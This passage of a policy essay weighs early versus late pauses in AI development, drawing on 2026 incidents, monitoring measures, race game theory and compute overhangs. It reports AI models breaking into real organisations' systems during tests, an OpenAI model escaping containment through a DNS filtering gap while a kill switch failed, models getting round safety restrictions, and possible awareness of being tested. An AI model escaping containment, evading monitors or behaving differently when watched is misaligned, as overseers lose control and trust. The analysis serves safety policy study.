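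That advice matters for a late pause, because a company that wants to continue could otherwise dismiss almost any alarming test result. Good results can also be disputed. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested. OpenAI said that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to get round safety restrictions, while UK AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings could be right, since the tests differed. A government that wanted agreed evidence before acting would not have had it in either case.

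Supporters of late delay can partly answer this objection, because awareness of being tested mostly undermines tests of a model's intentions. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, whether or not it believes the network is real. Thresholds based on ability should therefore be more reliable, unless models start to fail on purpose. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it suspects a test, as Anthropic did.

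But the decision to end a pause depends on judging a model's intentions, and that is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that let people or other AIs catch a misbehaving model. Many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May. This is moderately strong evidence for acting early, since good test results become less informative as AI gets closer to human level.

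### Warnings that took months to find

An emergency stop would depend on early warnings from weaker systems that misbehave openly. The incidents of 2026 are such warnings, and companies were slow to find some of them.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. In August, staff found a fourth case while preparing files for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January, about seven months before anyone at the company knew of it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first pass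 flagged. They found no other incident as serious.

Better monitoring has since shortened the delay, at least at OpenAI. When one of its models escaped a restricted environment on 20 September, an automated monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI had built much of that monitoring after an alarming earlier incident.

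### OpenAI's two pauses

In that earlier incident, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its strongest models in any research job where they could execute code or reach the internet, and then restarted jobs one at a time. In early August it found that Astra might have reached the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the attack and the Astra finding as the reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered the newest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while the company ran smaller ones to gather evidence about alignment.

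OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to stop the job. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Safety research had priority for the new, secure systems.

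OpenAI paused training in September after a research model escaped containment on the 20th. The model used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot outside. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed. On 25 September, OpenAI announced the pause and disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Some reports linked the pause to those agents, but OpenAI's incident report attributed it to the escape.

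OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the account it gave in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually try to break its containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. On 28 September, during the pause, it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour.

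These pauses, which no law required, are the best evidence so far against the idea that no company would stop in the middle of a race. They also give Grace some support, since the second pause covered more of OpenAI's work than the first and followed an incident the company considered less serious. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again.

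The two pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would take the long stop that a late pause requires. Together they lasted about 25 days, whereas Greenblatt's Plan C calls for two to nine months. Both followed an embarrassing incident, and neither began because a model had reached a planned stopping point. Both also had limited goals, and a security team can tell when it has closed a gap in a filter. Nobody yet has a way to tell when alignment is finished. OpenAI's progress also hardly seems to have slowed. Less than two months after the second pause, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat Zero Energy for about 40% of what its predecessor had cost to run.

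### What its rivals did

At first, OpenAI paused alone. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late September, the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown. 北京商报 also reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, frozen the settings of some training environments and stopped non-essential training. If this single report is right, Anthropic also slowed down somewhat after its own incidents.

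OpenAI's leaders went further in their statements. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult. OpenAI has also promised to argue for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop.

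By early December, no joint pause had followed. Pachocki's warning also came as OpenAI was describing how AI had accelerated its own research (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Safety wasn't the only reason to slow down. Astra was so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped taking new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that can't serve its customers gives up less by training more slowly, so it might lose some of its enthusiasm for slowing down once it has more chips.

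### Presidents, voters and money

Government willingness to stop AI moved in both directions during the autumn. On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than two weeks later, he met Xi Jinping and agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. The White House Accord came on 29 September, and a task force followed in early October. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

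Trump had dismissed the risk but set up a task force on it within three weeks, which gives some support to people who expect political will to grow as the danger becomes clearer. It gives little support to the hope that this will would lead to a halt, since Trump kept bringing up China and used America's lead as a reason to keep going. Supporters of burning a lead draw the opposite conclusion, because they think being well ahead lets a country stop without falling behind.

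In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

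The episode suggests that an agency can react quickly to a danger it understands. The NSA has spent decades making and breaking codes, so it could judge the findings for itself. No government agency has comparable experience of AI systems that escape control. The NSA also made only a request, and the companies responded with precautions, much as OpenAI had when Astra reached the Critical level. The evidence is a few days old and could still change, but so far it supports putting legal powers in place beforehand.

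Voters have been more willing to say no. On 3 November, they sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. This fits Grace's belief that people who dislike AI will act if given a way to. But opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A company that loses a site in one town can also build in another. So although the votes are decent evidence that AI companies are unpopular, they are weak evidence that the public would support a halt to training, whether early or late.

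OpenAI's finances give it a reason to avoid long pauses. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. In the third quarter the company reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending about twice what it earned. A two-week training pause doesn't interrupt sales, because customers keep using the released models. But during a nine-month pause, rivals could release better models, and investors who are paying for future growth might stop covering the losses. The figures therefore support Dickens's doubts about long pauses fairly strongly, though they don't contradict OpenAI's short ones. A pause that bound every company would remove much of the problem, since no rival could use the time to catch up.

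### When each side would stop if the other did

Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence may be a stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma many people assume it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so neither stops, even though both would prefer that everyone stopped. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, and either can leave at any time to catch a hare. Each hunter does better to wait if he expects the other to wait, and to leave if he expects the other to leave.

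Carlsmith gives an example with two rival countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between your country leading and the rival leading.

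To see what follows, give extinction a value of 0 and a world that your country leads a value of 1. Suppose that a world the rival leads is worth 0.5, that a shared one is worth 0.75, and that your country would win any race it entered. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives your country's results:

| | The rival rushes | The rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.50 |
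| You go slowly | 0.20 | 0.675 |

A country should rush if its rival rushes and go slowly if its rival goes slowly. Going slowly together doesn't require a treaty. Rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so each country would go slowly out of self-interest if it cared enough about surviving.

The trust needed to go slowly depends on how bad a rival-led world would be. With the values above, going slowly is the better choice if you think the rival is at least 63% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 37% if a rival-led world is worth 0.8, with the shared one still halfway between, and rises to 91% if a rival-led world is worth 0.2. Below about 0.11, rushing is better even if you are certain that the rival will stop, so the game is no longer a stag hunt. Leaders who see the other side's victory as almost as bad as extinction therefore have reason to rush whatever they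 expect the rival to do.

A leader who doubts the danger may also have reason to rush. Suppose a leader accepts the values in the table and the 10% risk from going slowly, but thinks rushing is less dangerous than it is in Carlsmith's example. If that leader puts the risk from rushing below about a third, rushing looks better whatever the rival does. Carlsmith points out that someone who thinks the danger isn't real might not even want an agreement that stopped everybody. That would be worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would at least like a deal. A president who calls the risk a hoax may be in that position, in which case better ways of checking on China would not change the choice.

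Trust is also harder with more players. If five rivals are each 90% likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is only 59%, just short of the 63% needed in the first example. A government can solve this among companies in its own country by ordering all of them to stop, but nobody can give that order to countries.

What leaders say about one another also matters, because in a stag hunt expectations can be self-fulfilling. If American officials keep insisting that China will never slow down, China has more reason to rush, and the officials will seem to have been right. In September, the two presidents' agreement to share information made mutual restraint slightly easier to expect, while Trump's promise not to slow down had the opposite effect.

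Countries could also rely on threats instead of trust. Some writers hope that the fear of sabotage will keep any one country from racing too far ahead, but Carlsmith thinks this looks dangerously unstable, partly because a country might develop a good defence against it. He suggests a variation in which countries that sign an agreement deliberately build their approved data centres where others could attack them. A government could then join without being sure that its rival would comply, because it would have a way to respond to cheating, but it would have to accept that a false alarm could start a war.

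## How long a pause can last and what happens when it ends

Whether governments pause AI development out of trust or under threat, the pause has to end somehow. They might lift it once they think it is safe to continue, it might expire on a set date, or it might collapse because somebody cheats. During the pause, companies may keep buying chips, and researchers may keep finding better training methods that the rules stop them from using at full scale. These unused chips and methods form an *overhang*, which can make AI progress jump when the pause ends.

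Companies could stockpile chips quickly during a pause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If companies stopped training for a year but kept buying chips at a matching pace, their next model could use five times as much computing power as their last. Scher and Thiergart also estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so a company with a flat budget could buy about 2.2 times as much after three years.

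The size of the overhang depends on the rules. A cap on training runs lets both chips and methods accumulate. Limits on chip-making hold back chips, and a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty holds back methods.

### After an early pause

An early pause can shorten the late stage, when many people think extra time is worth most. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By the same rule, a fivefold increase would make it about three times as fast.

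Suppose companies stop for a year, well before AI can do AI research, and the world's stock of AI chips grows fivefold in the meantime. Research then resumes where it left off. The intelligence explosion starts up to a year later but takes about four months instead of twelve. The world gains at most twelve early months, before the explosion, and loses about eight late ones, during it. The pause therefore helps only if a late month is worth less than about one and a half early ones. In the invented example used earlier, AI raises the speed of safety research from 1.2 times normal to 5 times, so a late month is worth about four early ones and the pause does more harm than good.

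The result changes if governments also limit chip-making. If the stock of chips grew by only 1.3 times during the year, the explosion would take about ten months. We would then lose only two late months, and the pause would be worth having even in that example. Without such limits, demand for chips would probably stay high even if companies couldn't train better models on them, since OpenAI ran short of computing power this year while serving its existing customers.

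An early pause is safer in one way if it collapses, because governments would have some time to react while companies built the better models needed to automate AI research. But if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI research will be automated in 2027, a pause that began now would leave at most about a year of normal progress before that point, and a large overhang would shorten that time.

Regulators who end a pause deliberately can avoid much of the jump by raising the legal limit on training runs gradually. If the overhang would allow a run 100 times as large as the limit, doubling the limit every three months would close the gap in about 20 months. Regulators can't do this if the deal has already collapsed.

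### Dry tinder

When a late pause ends, the jump in AI capabilities would start from AI that can already do AI research, or nearly can. This is Tom Davidson's main objection to Plan A in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought in July 2026. The plan holds back new methods from about 2030 but lets the number of chips keep growing. Davidson compares this to people who stop a fire at the gates of their city, then build huge structures out of dry tinder to help them study the fire.

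In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the stock of AI chips grows about fivefold a year at first and more slowly later. Davidson combines this with the project's estimate of how chips speed up an explosion:

| When the deal breaks down | Chips compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5 × 5 = 25 times | About two weeks |
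| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times | Less than a day |

The last row applies the same rule to four successive tenfold increases, and nobody knows whether it would hold that far. One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that research also needs time, since extra chips won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. If this kind of waiting made up 5% of the original year, the explosion would take about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. The objection makes the one-day figure hard to believe, but governments would still have only weeks to notice the breach, agree on a response and carry it out.

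Methods that are published but banned would make the problem worse. An international consortium would decide which methods published under Plan A are too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. More countries and companies would also have the chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion. Each would know that a rival might be a week from superintelligence, so each would be tempted to go first.

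How much harm the tinder does depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, the plan could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist. In its report on Anthropic, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating over the next year, which makes the second case look less likely.

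### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The AI Futures Project's answer to this problem is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, Larsen thinks building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious worry and both verification and destruction are reliable.

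Davidson doubts the last of these. Detecting a breach might take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over, or the cheat could have copied its models and methods to somewhere safe. A country planning to cheat could also prepare to defend its data centres and secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some data centres near the United States and others near China, neither country could destroy them all alone.

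Davidson worries most about whether leaders would order an attack. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation and so doesn't attack, but Plan A needs a country to attack even though its rival would then destroy its data centres too. To stop the cheating country from rebuilding, the attacker would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hold back, because mutual destruction would cut its computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth. In the scenario, China has about 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Each side also keeps some chips in storage that the other can't reach, and China has 8% of these and the United States 80%.

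As with Carlsmith's version of the idea, a false alarm could also start a war. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects vulnerable data centres to invite sabotage and seizure too, because each side might think it had to act before it lost the chance.

Davidson suggests some fixes. Countries could keep their armed forces away from their own data centres, and AI companies could train their models to refuse to look for holes in the verification system. As the overhang grew, governments could also let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detected a breach. That would remove the hesitation, but a mistake could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone could intervene. Governments would also have to trust AI with this decision while still pausing its development because they didn't trust it enough.

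### Limiting chips first

Davidson proposes instead to stop building data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better methods. If the deal then broke down, the explosion would be much slower, and countries would have less reason to fear that a rival could win in a week.

The main drawback is that AI might become harder to understand. Companies with plenty of chips can run very large models that write out their reasoning in words, but with fewer chips they would have more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. Davidson considers this a serious problem, but expects that people will have to learn to align such models eventually. Methods also leak more easily than chips, so a secret project would benefit more from official methods. Better security would help, and so would methods that work only at very large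 scale or on specialised chips.

The best argument for limiting chips first is that governments could change course later. If they found that they couldn't trust the new models, they could still build more data centres, although this would take time. Building the data centres first would mean having to destroy enormously valuable equipment if verification then didn't work. This seems to me a reason to change the early years of Plan A, when governments would know least about whether they could detect cheating, more than a reason to reject the plan. One commenter on the plan guessed that heavy restrictions on chips could provide 15–30 extra years in many possible futures, even if research continued.

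Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. He also worries that Plan A would help China nearly catch up with the United States in chips and methods, so China would be better placed in any race that followed a collapse. But he thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of a Chinese victory.

### How quickly a small project can catch up

Even a pause that nobody openly breaks can run out of time as methods improve. Carlsmith's calculation of how long this takes starts from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The time a secret project needs to match a paused leader is then

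catch-up time = halving time × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ project's computing power).

If a project has 10% of the leader's computing power, the amount of computing power required must halve 3.3 times before the project can match the leader, which gives Carlsmith's figure of a little over two years. A project with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, so they missed the gains from later teaching models to reason. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* covers all stages, and its best guess is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, it halves every 3.6 months, so a project with 10% of the computing power catches up in one year and a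 project with 1% in two.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Project with 10% catches up in | Project with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, used by Carlsmith | 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) | 3.5 times | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 9 times | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |
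| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 20 times | 9 months | 18 months |

The last estimate comes closest to measuring what a secret project would do. It tracks the least computing power anyone had used to reach a given score on a set of benchmarks between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the author averaged the results, and the author settled on 20 after considering other evidence. One critic thought the method unreliable because the individual results ranged from a factor of about 2 a year to about 30,000. But when asked to forecast the same measure, the critic gave a similar figure, a fall by a factor of about 13 over the following year.

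All of these figures are shaky. Epoch AI collected estimates of progress ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. It points out that tenfold progress each year would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. Better training data probably explains much of the progress. Developers also use stronger models to teach smaller ones, which a secret project could do only if it had access to the stronger models.

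Another possible explanation, which would make a pause more effective, is that much of what looked like a stream of new ideas came from adding computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to the transformer and training models on more data for their size. Both helped more as training runs grew. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If so, a small project would get less out of such methods, and a cap on training runs would slow the gains for everyone. This evidence is limited because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolated to 10^23.

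If the pause slowed progress from tenfold a year to threefold, Carlsmith's original answer would be about right again. If automated research kept progress at tenfold a year, finding ten times as many hidden chips would give governments only one more year. They could lower the legal limit on training as methods improved, as Carlsmith suggests, but after three years MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 10^21. The 16 chips that anyone may own without inspection under MIRI's treaty could perform that many operations in less than a day.

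This makes the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade for a secret project with 1.5% of existing chips look optimistic. By Carlsmith's formula, a project with 1.5% of a leader's computing power would match the leader in under two years if methods improved tenfold a year, and would need ten years only if they improved about 1.5 times a year. A secret project could take longer than the formula implies, because reaching an intelligence explosion may require more than matching a paused leader, and the project would have few chips for experiments. Still, the estimate of a decade depends on progress slowing a great deal, and under Plan A the secret project could read everyone's published methods.

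The newer estimates support Carlsmith's doubt that a pause could last for decades. They also make even a pause of a few years less secure unless governments find nearly all the chips.

### The odds that a deal fails

A deal can also fail because governments stop wanting it. Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance of failure within five years, split about evenly between the deal dissolving and the deal surviving but no longer working properly. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the chance at roughly 48% within ten years.

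Together, these figures imply that most of the danger comes early. If 35–40% of deals have failed after five years and 48% after ten, then only about 13–20% of the deals that last five years fail in the next five. If the failure rate is steady over the first five years, roughly one deal in four fails within three years, and more do if the risk is highest at the start. People who design a deal should therefore plan for a collapse in its first few years, before it has had time to achieve much.

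The estimates are judgements, since nobody has tried a deal like this. *A short summary of AI 2040* cites the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after thirty years, and estimates that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade. Both figures also start from an existing deal, and Friedman doubts that the two sides could agree on one that either would keep. Access to American methods and time for Chinese companies to catch up would attract Beijing, but could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Inspectors can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but they can't give a new president a reason to keep them. A ten-year deal that began in 2029 would have to survive two American presidential elections.

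### If the deal collapses after three years

Lifland prefers Plan A to a halt partly because it would leave more safety research behind if the deal collapsed. Davidson's argument implies that the speed of the race after a collapse matters too. The table uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as many chips make an explosion five times as fast, and assumes that an explosion at the start of the deal would have taken a year. The research figures are the invented ones used earlier to compare the two plans.

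| After three years | Halt, chip growth limited | Halt, chips keep growing | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips compared with the start | 2.2 times | About 100 times | About 100 times |
| Length of an intelligence explosion | About 7 months | About two weeks | About two weeks |
| Best AI available | The same as at the start | The same as at the start | Much better, though still below top experts |
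| Safety research done | 6 years' worth | 6 years' worth | 12 years' worth |

The middle column shows the worst outcome. It has as many stockpiled chips as Plan A but only half the research, so anyone campaigning for a halt has a strong reason to include chip-making.

The choice between the other two is harder. In the earlier example, which left out the overhang, twelve years of research gave a 60% chance of surviving the race and six years gave 50%. If having two weeks instead of seven months lowered the chance of survival by more than ten percentage points, the halt would be better, even before counting the risk of a fatal mistake while scaling. That seems plausible, because people could check very little in two weeks. But under Plan A the world would enter the race with better AI systems that researchers had spent three years trying to make trustworthy, and those systems could do safety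 work as fast as their rivals did capabilities research.

The halt would also leave companies with further to go before an explosion could begin, since nobody would have trained a better model for three years. But this advantage shrinks if secret projects keep improving their methods. If those methods became ten times more efficient each year, then after three years a project with 0.1% of a paused leader's computing power could match it. Under Plan A, the legal projects would have advanced during those years.

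Davidson's alternative, slow scaling with few chips, would probably do better after a collapse than any column in the table. The explosion would take about seven months, as in the first column. Researchers would have had better AI to work with than under a halt, but less computing power than under Plan A. The approach would depend on whether they could understand the smaller models and keep the new methods from leaking.
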